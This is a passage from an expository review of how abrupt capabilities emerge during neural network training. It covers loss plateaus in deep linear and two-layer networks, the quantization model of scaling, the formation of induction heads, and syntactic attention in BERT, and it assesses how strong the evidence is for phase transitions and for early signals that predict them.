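The experiment is evidence for a scaling rule in one artificial language as the amount of data grows. It didn't vary the size of the transformer, so it doesn't show whether a capability would appear at a threshold number of parameters. *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis* (Lubana, 2024), an earlier workshop version, called the theory "qualitative", and the conference version still claims only a strong qualitative match.

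*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a later textbook-style treatment, makes the stronger claim that a capability appears if and only if a graph of learned regularities percolates. The experiment contradicts this if the graph consists of pairs in the training data, because the transformer still performed near chance long after that graph had percolated. The claim could hold for links the model has learned, but nobody measured those directly.

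More varied data could also cause a delay for reasons other than percolation. *The emergence of sparse attention*, by Lampinen, D'Angelo and colleagues, finds that transformers take longer to learn to pick out the few relevant parts of their input when the data are more diverse, and that repetition can speed up this learning. Adding properties makes the invented language more diverse, so only the exact size of the delay can distinguish percolation from this explanation.

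Direct replications are hard to find, but other researchers have studied the link between connected data and generalisation. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) analyses two-step tasks with a "substitution graph", which joins inputs that the training examples show to be interchangeable. It uses random-graph theory to prove how many examples are enough for a learner that relies on these substitutions to handle new combinations with high probability. It also constructs tasks on which slightly fewer examples would probably not be enough. These results apply to an idealised learner, which a transformer may or may not resemble.

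*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) distinguishes new combinations of data within a fixed task from new tasks built from known operations. Inferring an unseen property is an example of the first, so a threshold for such inferences wouldn't imply that a model suddenly becomes able to perform new sequences of operations.

*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) reports a related result in a full-sized language model, with prompt length as the control variable. Llama 3 read sequences of words that traced steps through a hidden network, such as a ring or a grid, and had to continue with a word that was a neighbour in the network. Accuracy began to rise rapidly after a critical amount of text, and the model's internal representations of the words rearranged to match the network. Copying neighbours from earlier in the prompt couldn't account for the results.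 This resembles the change in the small transformer, but the model's parameters stayed fixed, so it isn't a transition in training.

### The shared structure as a precursor

In the invented language, measures of the shared structure rose before performance on the narrow tasks did. Grammaticality rose hundreds of steps before the first jump in unscrambling and conditional generation, and descriptive accuracy began to rise slightly before the second improvement in both tasks. Lubana and colleagues treat these measures as order parameters and say they are enough to predict roughly when performance on the narrower tasks will improve.

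If the exponents hold, the start of descriptive accuracy would provide more warning of descriptive unscrambling in larger languages. The time at which descriptive accuracy starts grows as the square root of the number of properties, and the time at which unscrambling starts grows as its 1.5th power, so the ratio between the two times grows in proportion to the number of properties. Ten times as many properties would make the ratio ten times larger. That is a long extrapolation from a 2.6-fold range, especially with an exponent that nobody can explain.

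A structure can also form without becoming useful, as the linking entity did for a long time in Wang and colleagues' model. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the network-tracing task and again found that the models' internal representations came to match the network. But the models often couldn't use those representations flexibly for anything else.

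Descriptive accuracy stays close to chance until the transition, so it cannot be used to predict when the transition will come. A developer could instead count the links in the training data, but the count alone would place the transition far too early, so it would have to be calibrated on smaller languages. For example, if the transition came at step 5,000 with 14,800 properties, the square-root rule would predict step 8,100 with 38,800 properties.

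Developers of ordinary language models would first have to know what to measure. Lubana and colleagues suggest finding tasks on which performance jumps at the same time, guessing what those tasks have in common, and building a test for that shared feature that can predict the jump in another training run. This could warn about a capability that an earlier model has already acquired, but not about one appearing for the first time. They propose trying the method on Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training.

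## Skills learned one at a time, and the plateau before each

In Lubana and colleagues' experiment, the transformer still performed near chance on the properties long after its training data had connected them. Percolation can't explain this delay, because it describes the data and not the learning. Gradient descent can cause long delays on its own, because it may spend most of its time on a loss plateau and then learn something in a short burst.

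### Two weights in a row

The simplest example has two weights, $a$ and $b$. A signal passes through one and then the other, so the network multiplies its input by $ab$, and training has to bring this product to a target strength $s$. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case exactly. If the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2$, gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

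$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(s-ab),$$

with time $t$ in units set by the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so when both are tiny neither can grow quickly, even though the error is at its largest. A single weight $w$ would follow $dw/dt = s-w$ and learn fastest at the start, with no plateau.

If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and their product $u = ab$ follows

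$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}},$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value. This is an S-shaped curve. For $s = 1$ it gives these times:

| Starting value of the product | Time to half strength | Time from 10% to 90% | Rise time divided by time to half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.000001 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.000000000001 | 13.8 | 2.2 | 0.16 |

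A smaller starting value lengthens the plateau but leaves the rise unchanged. The plateau disappears on a logarithmic scale, because while $u$ is small it multiplies by about 7.4 in every unit of time, so its logarithm grows linearly. Starting from one millionth, $u$ reaches 0.01 at $t = 4.6$. This is two-thirds of the time it takes to reach half strength, but the loss has fallen by only 2%.

The last column shows how well this model meets the strict definition of "sharp". The rise gets shorter relative to the plateau as the starting weights shrink, but it becomes a true jump only in the limit where they reach zero. The ratio of rise length to plateau length falls slowly, since squaring the starting value only halves it.

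### Stronger patterns first

Saxe and colleagues used the two-weight case to understand linear networks, which have many weights but no nonlinear units. The relation between inputs and outputs in the training data splits into separate patterns, or modes. The strength $s$ of a mode measures how closely its input pattern goes with its output pattern. In data about living things, the difference between plants and animals might be a strong mode, and the difference between two species of finch a weak one.

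For suitable starting weights, each mode follows its own S-shaped curve without affecting the others. The learning time is roughly proportional to $1/s$, so a mode with half the strength takes about twice as long to appear and twice as long to rise. The loss therefore falls in steps, one for each mode. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that the formula also approximated learning in networks with small random starting weights, and even in a nonlinear network trained on the same task. They expected the nonlinear result to depend on the problem.

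Between steps, the network sits close to a saddle point, where the loss is flat in every direction to a first approximation but still falls along some of them. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes how the network stays near each saddle for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the starting scale, then moves to the next in a time that doesn't depend on that scale.

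### A smooth loss made of small jumps

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that a language model's overall loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill abruptly, because the loss averages over many skills. They suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of discrete skills, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. They also assume that a model learns the most useful skills first, and that the frequencies at which skills are useful follow a power law.

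Suppose that the $k$-th skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and that learning it lowers the loss on those predictions by a fixed amount. After $n$ skills, the excess loss is proportional to the combined frequency of everything the model has yet to learn:

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

This is a power law in the number of skills. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the total number of parameters $N$, and the excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If learning a skill requires a fixed number of examples, the model learns every skill that appears at least that many times in the data. Then $n$ grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, where $D$ is the amount of data, and the excess loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. The same exponent applies to training steps if the time to learn a skill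 is inversely proportional to its frequency.

Michaud and colleagues tested the argument on a task they built to satisfy its assumptions. A parity problem asks whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Their dataset mixed 500 such problems, each using a different set of three bits out of 100, and each input included a label indicating which problem to solve. The problem frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$, so the hundredth problem was about 630 times rarer than the first. They trained networks with one hidden layer and varied the width, the amount of data and the number of training steps.

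The average loss fell roughly as a power law along each axis. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, generally sooner for more frequent problems. The results were noisier when the researchers varied width, possibly because the starting weights influenced which problems a small network learned. The experiment shows that many abrupt changes can add up to a smooth curve, but not that language is made up of separate problems like these.

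### The search for discrete skills in Pythia

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on about 10 million individual tokens. If each prediction depended on one skill, its loss should drop once, at the model size where that skill appears. Some tokens showed this pattern, but for most the loss improved at several sizes. The researchers suggest that these predictions draw on several skills. This makes the theory hard to refute, since a gradual curve can always be a sum of many small jumps. Even the sharp drops may be noise, because there was only one training run for each model size.

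They also tried to identify the skills. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, they computed the gradient, which describes how changing each parameter would affect the loss on that token. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that the model probably uses the same internal mechanism to predict them. Many groups made sense, such as one in which the model was continuing a sequence of numbers.

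The theory predicts the sizes of the groups from the scaling law. The loss of the six smaller models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so group size should fall with rank as a power law with a slope of about −1.08. The researchers measured −1.24 and estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The prediction fits the measurement, but so would any slope between −1.04 and −1.44, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ between 0.04 and 0.44. Doubling the number of skills reduces the excess loss by 3% at the lower end of that range and by 26% at the upper end. The grouping also does not show whether the model learned these skills abruptly, because it used a single finished model.

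Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Later evidence is somewhat more favourable to their assumption. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average loss had hidden.

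The order of learning is also in dispute. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps, so real networks improve faster with training than the model predicts. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, makes the two exponents equal, as they would be if each new skill took about as long to learn as the last. A skill's rarity would then have much less effect on when it appears.

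### A formula for when each skill appears

Michaud and colleagues assumed abrupt learning. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024), it follows from the same mathematics as the two weights. The model has a ready-made function for every skill, and it only has to increase the strength of that function, which is the product of two weights. For a skill with frequency $p_k$, the strength $R_k$ grows towards its target $S$ as

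$$\frac{R_k}{S} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k S t}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is the S-shaped curve again, with frequency setting the speed.

A real network has to find the function for each skill as well as strengthen it. Nam and colleagues allowed for this with one constant for each control variable. They fitted the constants to networks that learned a single parity problem, then used those values to predict how networks with one hidden layer would learn five problems of different frequencies.

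| Control variable | Fitted constant | How the trained networks differed from the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Learning 22 times slower than with ready-made functions | Took longer to finish learning each skill |
| Training data | 800 examples per skill | Learned less from the first examples, then improved more abruptly |
| Parameters | 4 hidden units per skill | Varied widely between runs, and sometimes learned a rarer skill in place of a commoner one |

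The predictions matched the times, data sizes and widths at which the skills appeared fairly well. The skill frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.6$, so the fifth skill was 13 times rarer than the first and should take 13 times as long to appear. A dataset would need about 1,350 examples to include 800 of the first skill, and about 17,700 to include 800 of the fifth. In a small transformer, Nam and colleagues tested only the timing, and the skills again appeared at times inversely proportional to their frequencies.

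This is a stronger result than fitting a curve after the fact, because the constants came from a simpler experiment. But unlike skills in language, the five problems were equally hard, no two applied to the same input, and each had an identifying label.

Rarer skills don't appear more sharply, either. The fifth skill takes 13 times as long as the first to start improving, and its rise also lasts 13 times as long. On a logarithmic time axis, its curve has the same shape as the first skill's but lies further to the right. Longer answers similarly shifted Schaeffer and colleagues' accuracy curve without narrowing it.

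### Progress that accuracy does not show

Parity problems suit this research because a network that uses only some of the bits that determine the answer does no better than chance. If there are three such bits, accuracy shows no sign of progress until the network has nearly found all three.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) presents evidence that gradient descent does not find the right three bits out of 50 by randomly searching the 19,600 possible sets. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first attempt than on any particular later one, but none of a million training runs succeeded near the start. Runs with the same starting weights and different random examples took about the same time to learn. Widening the network stopped helping after a point, whereas a random search would keep getting faster with more units searching in parallel.

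From the first step, the gradient averaged over many examples is slightly larger for the relevant bits than for the others. In one simple case that Barak and colleagues analysed, with four relevant bits out of about 50, the difference is on the order of 1/350, and detecting it takes roughly 100,000 examples. The difference may not be visible in any single batch, but it accumulates across batches because it always points the same way.

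In their experiments, accuracy stayed near chance through a long plateau while the weights on the relevant bits gradually grew. The researchers tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which can be measured without knowing which bits are relevant. This change grew during the plateau and distinguished a network learning parity from one trained on noise.

Barak and colleagues proved that, for an idealised network and at least three relevant bits, the share of training time spent with an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as the number of input bits grows. The transition therefore narrows relative to the plateau, as it should in a phase transition where training steps are the control variable and the number of input bits is the system size.

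The plateau also depends on the network's design. In two-layer networks with 100 or 1,000 units that raise their input to a power, the error fell steadily from the start, so a capability that appears suddenly in one design can appear gradually in another.

### How long the wait lasts

Adding a third small weight in series makes the plateau much longer. Each weight then grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so three equal weights of size $w$ initially follow $dw/dt = sw^2$. The plateau lasts about $1/(sw_0)$, where $w_0$ is the starting size, whereas with two weights its length grows only logarithmically in $1/w_0$.

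In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) proved a similar rule for deep networks with smooth nonlinear units. The length of the first plateau depends on how many layers start with small weights, not on the total number of layers. If the starting scale of those weights falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the plateau roughly doubles with two such layers and becomes 10 times longer with three and 100 times longer with four. With only one such layer, the plateau's length hardly depends on the scale.

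During a plateau, the direction of a unit's weights can change a great deal while their size barely does. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of two-layer networks as two repeating phases. First, dormant units, which contribute almost nothing to the output, slowly turn towards whatever direction would best reduce the remaining error. Then one of them grows quickly, the loss drops, and the remaining error changes, which gives the other dormant units a new direction to turn towards. This description predicts the order, timing and size of the drops. It also correctly predicts that networks learning addition with wraparound, as on a clock face, acquire wave-like features in order of strength. Kunin and colleagues assume very small starting weights, so their account doesn't apply to networks with very large ones, which train in a different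 regime.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a version of the averaging argument. Their two-layer network learns a target made of many features whose strengths fall off as a power law. It learns each feature abruptly, but the total loss follows a smooth power law. Unlike Nam and colleagues, they prove that the features are learned separately instead of assuming it. The transitions also become shorter relative to the plateaus before them as the number of inputs grows, so they too meet the strict definition.

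Networks sometimes start learning several features at once. Rawal and DeWeese's networks, which output a single number, start learning all the target's features together when they leave the first plateau. Their theory requires that the inputs predict part of the target linearly. The network learns only this linear part in the first escape, and every feature contributes to it. Ren and colleagues' targets have no linear part, and it is unknown which kind of target is more like language. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that no one has yet proved that learning proceeds step by step throughout training, especially in deeper networks.

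In transformers, the slow part may be learning where to look. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks. On the plateau, the models often found a partial solution, repeated themselves in their output, and represented different tokens almost identically. Meanwhile their attention, which determines the tokens the model draws on, was slowly improving. When the researchers intervened on attention directly, the length of the plateau changed significantly. They also saw the repetition and the similar representations early in the training of Pythia and of OLMo, another family of language models. That supports a resemblance between the early stages of training, though it doesn't show that particular skills in those models emerge from plateaus of this kind. (Some attention heads in language models do form suddenly.)

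### What a half-trained model already contains

These theories predict that a skill still on its plateau has a precursor inside the model. In the two-weight case, two measurements of the product are enough to forecast when it will reach half strength. Starting from one millionth, the product is 0.000055 at $t = 2$ and 0.00040 at $t = 3$. That growth rate gives a forecast of $t = 6.9$, which is correct, although the loss has fallen by less than 0.1% by $t = 3$.

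The forecast depends on knowing the growth law. With three small weights, the logarithm of the signal barely changes at first and then accelerates, so extending its early trend as a straight line would predict the jump far too late. If $w$ starts at 0.01 and $s = 1$, $w$ has only doubled halfway through the plateau and reaches 0.1 after 90% of it. The reciprocal $1/w$ falls in a straight line from 100 towards zero, so extending that line predicts the jump at the right time.

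Early progress can be very hard to detect in the networks that Ren and colleagues study. They measure how well a unit lines up with a feature by the squared overlap, which is 1 for a perfect match. With 10,000 inputs, it starts at around 1/10,000. In the fastest-learning case that their theorem covers, it would still be only 1/5,000 halfway through the wait before the unit learns the feature, and 1/100 when 99% of the wait is over. A researcher who already knew the feature could track this growth, but one who didn't would probably miss it among thousands of other small changes. Tracking the largest weight change worked for a network learning one parity problem, but it would be of little use in a language model that is learning many skills at once.

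### Skills that do not fit in a small model

When the number of parameters is the control variable, there may be no internal signal. In Nam and colleagues' formula, a network fills its capacity with the most frequent skills, and a skill that doesn't fit has a strength of exactly zero, however long the network trains. The exception is the most frequent skill that doesn't fit, which may have some of the hidden units it needs. If each skill needs four units and the network has three left over, that skill would reach 75% of full strength and all rarer ones would stay at zero.

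Michaud and colleagues suggest basing forecasts on how often a skill appears in the training data. If the frequencies follow the power law implied by Pythia's loss, a skill ten times rarer than one a model has just learned should need about ten times the data and 8.4 times the parameters, or 6.4 times the parameters with the steeper slope measured from the groups of tokens. The forecast is not very sensitive to the exponent, but it assumes that all skills take up equal capacity in the model and are equally hard to learn. Rarity didn't explain why Okawa and colleagues' diffusion model learned colour late, for example.

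*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization argument to models trained on the same text several times. Repeating text adds no new rare skills to the data, so frequency still limits what a model can learn, and the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available.

A flat score can therefore come from too little training, too few distinct examples or too few parameters, and each needs a different remedy. A developer could tell these causes apart by changing one at a time in a small model and measuring the internal signal for the skill. If the signal grows with further training on fresh text, the skill is on a plateau and the developer can forecast its arrival. If more training and more distinct examples both leave the signal flat, but the signal appears in a slightly wider network, capacity was the limit and nothing inside the smaller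 model could have predicted the skill.

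## Attention circuits that form suddenly

The best-documented sudden change in the training of real language models is the formation of a small circuit that repeats patterns. The circuit consists of attention heads, which a transformer uses to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head divides its attention among the available tokens and copies information from each in proportion to that token's share.

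### How the induction circuit works

Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and the name "Ada" appears again later. If each word is one token, the induction circuit predicts "Lovelace" in three steps:

1. A head in an early layer attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The representation of "Lovelace" now includes the information that "Ada" came before it.
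2. A head in a later layer, called the induction head, looks for a token that came after an earlier "Ada" and attends to "Lovelace".
3. The induction head copies what it finds there, which raises the probability of "Lovelace" as the next token.

The rule works for any two tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training. It normally requires at least two layers, because the induction head searches for information that the first head has to supply.

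### A bump in the loss

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, with one run each. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 within a short stretch of training and then stayed level. After the rise, the probability of the correct token was typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, up from at most 1.2 times.

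Induction heads formed during the same stretch of training. The loss also fell unusually fast, leaving a visible bump in a curve that otherwise flattened steadily. The bump suggests that predictions changed across much of the text, because an ability like arithmetic affects too few tokens to show up in the average loss.

The changes in individual predictions fit how the circuit works. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the model became much better at completing the name "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

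The change didn't require a large model. The small models in the study had one to six layers, and every one with at least two layers went through the change after about 1 to 3 billion tokens of training. The full-scale models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, went through it after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and their in-context learning ended up at about the same level regardless of size. The control variable for this jump is therefore the amount of training, and the only threshold in model size was between one layer and two.

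The evidence is less certain about how abrupt the change was in the full-scale models. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 saved copies of each, with the number of training steps mostly doubling from one copy to the next. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is about as wide as one of those gaps, so the change could have been sudden or spread throughout it. The small models give better evidence, with 200 evenly spaced copies over 10 billion tokens.

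### Which evidence is causal

Induction heads and in-context learning appeared together, but this is only a correlation. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could use information about the previous token when deciding where to attend. This let a single layer implement the whole circuit. With the change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, which they had never done before, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

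They also removed individual heads from trained small models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. The result was less clear in models that also had feedforward layers, which process each token separately, because in-context learning could then come from the two kinds of layer working together. The researchers did not run this test on the full-scale models. They rated their strongest evidence as follows:

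| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feedforward layers | Full-scale models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlations and the known mechanism |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In the largest model, some heads that copied repeated text also did something more abstract. One head lined up the words of a sentence with their translations. Another, on a task that required matching phrases by category, such as a month followed by an animal, placed about 65% of its attention on correct earlier examples. These examples make it plausible that induction heads play a broad role, but they don't measure how large that role is.

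Olsson and colleagues also raise the possibility that during the bump, a model is learning more generally how to pass information between layers, which would make induction heads and many other circuits possible. The jump in capability would still be real, but induction heads would explain only part of it.

### Why the parts appear together

The first head's record of the previous token does not help the circuit until another head searches for it, and that search fails without the record. This resembles the network with two weights in a row, where neither weight could grow quickly while the other was tiny, and the output followed an S-shaped curve.

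In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) worked out how the parts of a network with two single-head attention layers depend on one another. A typical prompt contained eight items, each followed by a label, and then a ninth item of the same class as one of the eight. The network had to choose the ninth item's label from 32 possibilities. Most training prompts used new items with random labels, so the network had to find the answer in the prompt.

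Accuracy first rose slowly as the network learned to choose at random among the eight labels in the prompt, which improved its odds from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Then accuracy jumped to nearly 100%.

In a simplified model of the circuit, let $a$ be the share of the first head's attention that goes to the previous token, and let $m$ be how strongly the second head responds to a match. With $N$ labelled items in the prompt, the share of the second head's attention that reaches the correct label is

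$$A = \frac{e^{ma}}{e^{ma}+2N}.$$

The $2N$ stands for all the other tokens that compete for attention. With eight labelled items, the formula gives these values:

| | Weak match ($m=1$) | Strong match ($m=5$) |
|---|---|---|
| First head spreads its attention evenly ($a=1/9$) | 7% | 10% |
| First head attends only to the previous token ($a=1$) | 15% | 90% |

Improving one part alone raises the correct label's share by a few percentage points, and improving both raises it to 90%.

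A third quantity, $c$, is how strongly the network's final layers turn the label they receive into a prediction. When all three quantities are small, the gradient on $m$ is proportional to $c$, and the gradient on the first head's attention is proportional to both $c$ and $m$, so neither head can learn much until $c$ has grown. Since $c$ also helps the network choose among the labels in the prompt, it can grow before the circuit exists. It grows slowly, and then both heads learn quickly.

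This account predicts that the circuit will be harder to learn if guessing among the labels in the prompt has no benefit. Reddy tested this by reducing the number of possible labels to eight, so every prompt contained all of them. In a simplified version of the network, only two of six runs learned the full solution, and the others slowly settled on a worse one. The full network also failed to learn it reliably. The partial solution on the plateau therefore seems to help the circuit form, although Reddy notes that some standard training techniques for large language models could make this slow phase unnecessary.

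### Fixing parts of the circuit in place

A mathematical model can reproduce a sudden change without explaining it correctly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether the circuit forms suddenly because its parts depend on one another to form. They fixed some parts in place throughout training, so the rest of the network could learn as if those parts had already formed. If the explanation is right, the change should no longer be sudden when only one part is left to learn.

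Their task used images of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two labelled characters and then a third to label, with five possible labels in all. The two-layer transformer's accuracy levelled off at 50%, when the model gave equal weight to the two labels in the prompt, and then rose suddenly to 99.99%. For the tests below, the researchers used a version with a single head in the second layer.

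| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Where the first head attends | What it copies, matching and copying the label | Much the same |
| The first head's entire operation | Matching and copying the label | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | The first head and matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
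| The first head and copying the label | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| The first head and matching | Copying the label | A smooth decline |

The sudden drop remained when the model still had two parts to learn, but largely disappeared when it had only one. This is causal evidence that the change is abrupt because the parts depend on one another. The experiment also identified a third part, copying, which earlier researchers had often assumed was easy to learn.

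The length of a plateau and the suddenness of the drop that follows are separate questions. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024), which studies a matrix-completion task, discusses a claim that plateaus are longer because of softmax, the function that converts a head's scores into attention shares. The paper objects that shortening a plateau doesn't explain why the drop at the end is sudden. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, holding all but one part fixed changed both the shape of the curve and its timing.

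The data determines which part of the circuit delays the others. When Singh and colleagues added more classes of characters, matching took longer to learn but copying didn't, while adding more labels made copying take much longer but not matching. Either change delayed the whole circuit. *The emergence of sparse attention* reports a similar delay with diverse data, so a developer might change when a circuit forms without changing model size. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this.

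Their results also show that removing one head at a time can make an important head look unimportant. In a network with eight heads in the second layer, the strongest head could reach 98% accuracy alone, but removing it lowered accuracy by only about a percentage point because the other heads could do the same work. The extra heads did speed up training, since networks with only one active head in that layer took longer to learn the task.

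### Attention to syntax before grammar

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a different attention structure in BERT, a masked language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. Some of its heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a verb to its object. The researchers measured this specialisation by how accurately the heads' attention identified grammatically connected words.

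In each of three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Attention to syntax rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Shortly afterwards, the model began to improve quickly at choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs that differed in one feature. Both jumps also appeared on continuous metrics, so pass-or-fail scoring doesn't explain them.

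Chen and colleagues dated each jump by looking for the point where a curve's slope increased most. Even a smooth curve has such a point, so this method can show which of two changes came first but can't show that either is a phase transition.

Researchers tested whether grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention by adding a penalty to the loss for attention between grammatically connected words. A model trained with this penalty throughout never showed the later jump in grammatical ability, and its loss remained worse than an ordinary model's. Rewarding the same kind of attention improved the loss early in training but left the model worse off later. In the rewarded model, grammatical ability began to rise before attention to syntax had levelled off, so the attention structure apparently didn't have to be complete for grammatical ability to improve.

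The penalty is strong evidence that grammatical ability depends on attention between related words. It is weaker evidence that specialised heads are necessary, because the penalty also made it harder for the model to get information from those words in any other way.

Penalising attention to syntax for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model later in training, although the advantage faded in longer runs. With the penalty in place, the loss showed another sudden change at about 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy that syntactic attention normally crowds out.

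### A claimed phase transition in a very small model

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. The researchers trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict the next character in a collection of Shakespeare's writing, in five runs of 600 epochs. They report a transition around epochs 230 to 250, when the average length of correctly spelled words in the generated text rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different misspelled words peaked at about the same time and then fell sharply. The training and validation losses stayed smooth throughout.

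These results show a steep score, the weakest of the three meanings of "sharp". They are poor evidence of a steep capability, because the model normally generated text by choosing the most probable next character. Suppose that after "yo", the probability of "u" rises from 49% to 51% and a single competing letter accounts for the rest. This small change switches the model from never writing "you" at that point to always writing it.

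The study's main statistic has a similar problem. The study divides the generated text into blocks of 21 words, counts the correct words in each block, and divides the variance of these counts by their mean. This ratio fell below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect words, which the study interprets as a reorganisation of the model. But if each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the ratio is $1-p$ for correct words and $p$ for incorrect ones. If $p$ rises gradually from 10% to 90%, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Most of the reported reversal could therefore come from the model spelling more words correctly.

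The study also interprets the peak in the number of different misspellings as a sign that the model had to cross a barrier between two states, but a gradual change could produce the same peak. A model that has learned little repeats a few fragments such as "th", and one that has learned a lot makes few mistakes, so the variety of mistakes is greatest in between. But the simple formula leaves some details unexplained, such as a brief return of the correct-word ratio towards 1 near the reported transition.

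To show a phase transition in the strict sense, the researchers would have to find that the change becomes narrower as the system grows. They trained only one size of model and left this test to future work. They also did not examine the model's internal workings.

The evidence on induction heads meets the middle standard, which requires the capability to change steeply, because the measure of in-context learning is a difference between losses, with no pass/fail threshold. It doesn't meet the strict standard, because the checkpoints of the full-scale models were too far apart in training to show whether the transition narrows as models grow.

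### What is visible before the score moves

If these circuits form from parts that depend on one another, the most obvious precursor is a partial solution. In the labelling tasks, this was the ability to choose a label from the prompt without knowing which one was correct. An evaluator could detect it from the model's answers alone, since Reddy's network would score about 12.5% this way, compared with 3% for guessing at random among all the labels. But Singh and colleagues' transformer scored 50% throughout its plateau, so its score didn't indicate when the plateau would end.

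Attention might be a better guide to timing, since it improved slowly during the plateau in Gopalani and Hu's transformers. Their intervention on attention also changed how repetitive the output was and how similar the representations of different tokens became, which suggests that slow learning of attention causes these symptoms.

In Reddy's network, by contrast, the two attention patterns that make up the circuit appeared only at the jump. The total attention to all the labels in the prompt rose earlier. This rise was not necessary for the jump, which still occurred in a simplified model that could not attend more to labels than to items. A quantity can therefore rise before every jump without helping to cause it.

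The difference between the two studies may come from their tasks, but early growth can also be too small to notice. In Reddy's formula, the correct label's share of the attention rises from 5.9% to 6.5% as $m$ grows from 0 to 1, if the first head still spreads its attention evenly. To detect such a change, a researcher would have to know which label to track and average over many prompts.

BERT's attention to syntax gave a clearer signal, since it jumped before grammatical ability did. The warning was short, however, because both changes fell within the same steep drop in the loss. The jump in attention was also sudden, so forecasting it would require a still earlier precursor. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of syntactic attention and the model's abilities across training runs with different random starting weights, so its strength did not indicate how good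 a model would become.

Singh and colleagues found that each part of the circuit formed much faster when the others were already there. A developer could therefore train each part separately, with the others fixed in place, on several versions of a dataset. This offers another way to forecast which version would delay the circuit, without waiting through a full plateau each time. It only works for a circuit that researchers have already found and separated into its parts.

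## Switches between competing solutions during training

In the transitions described so far, a network acquires a good solution it previously lacked. A transition can also occur when two solutions to the same task compete, with one having the advantage while data or training time is limited and the other having it later. If the two behave very differently, the capability can jump when the advantage shifts, even if neither solution changes much at that moment.

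### Weighing accuracy against complexity

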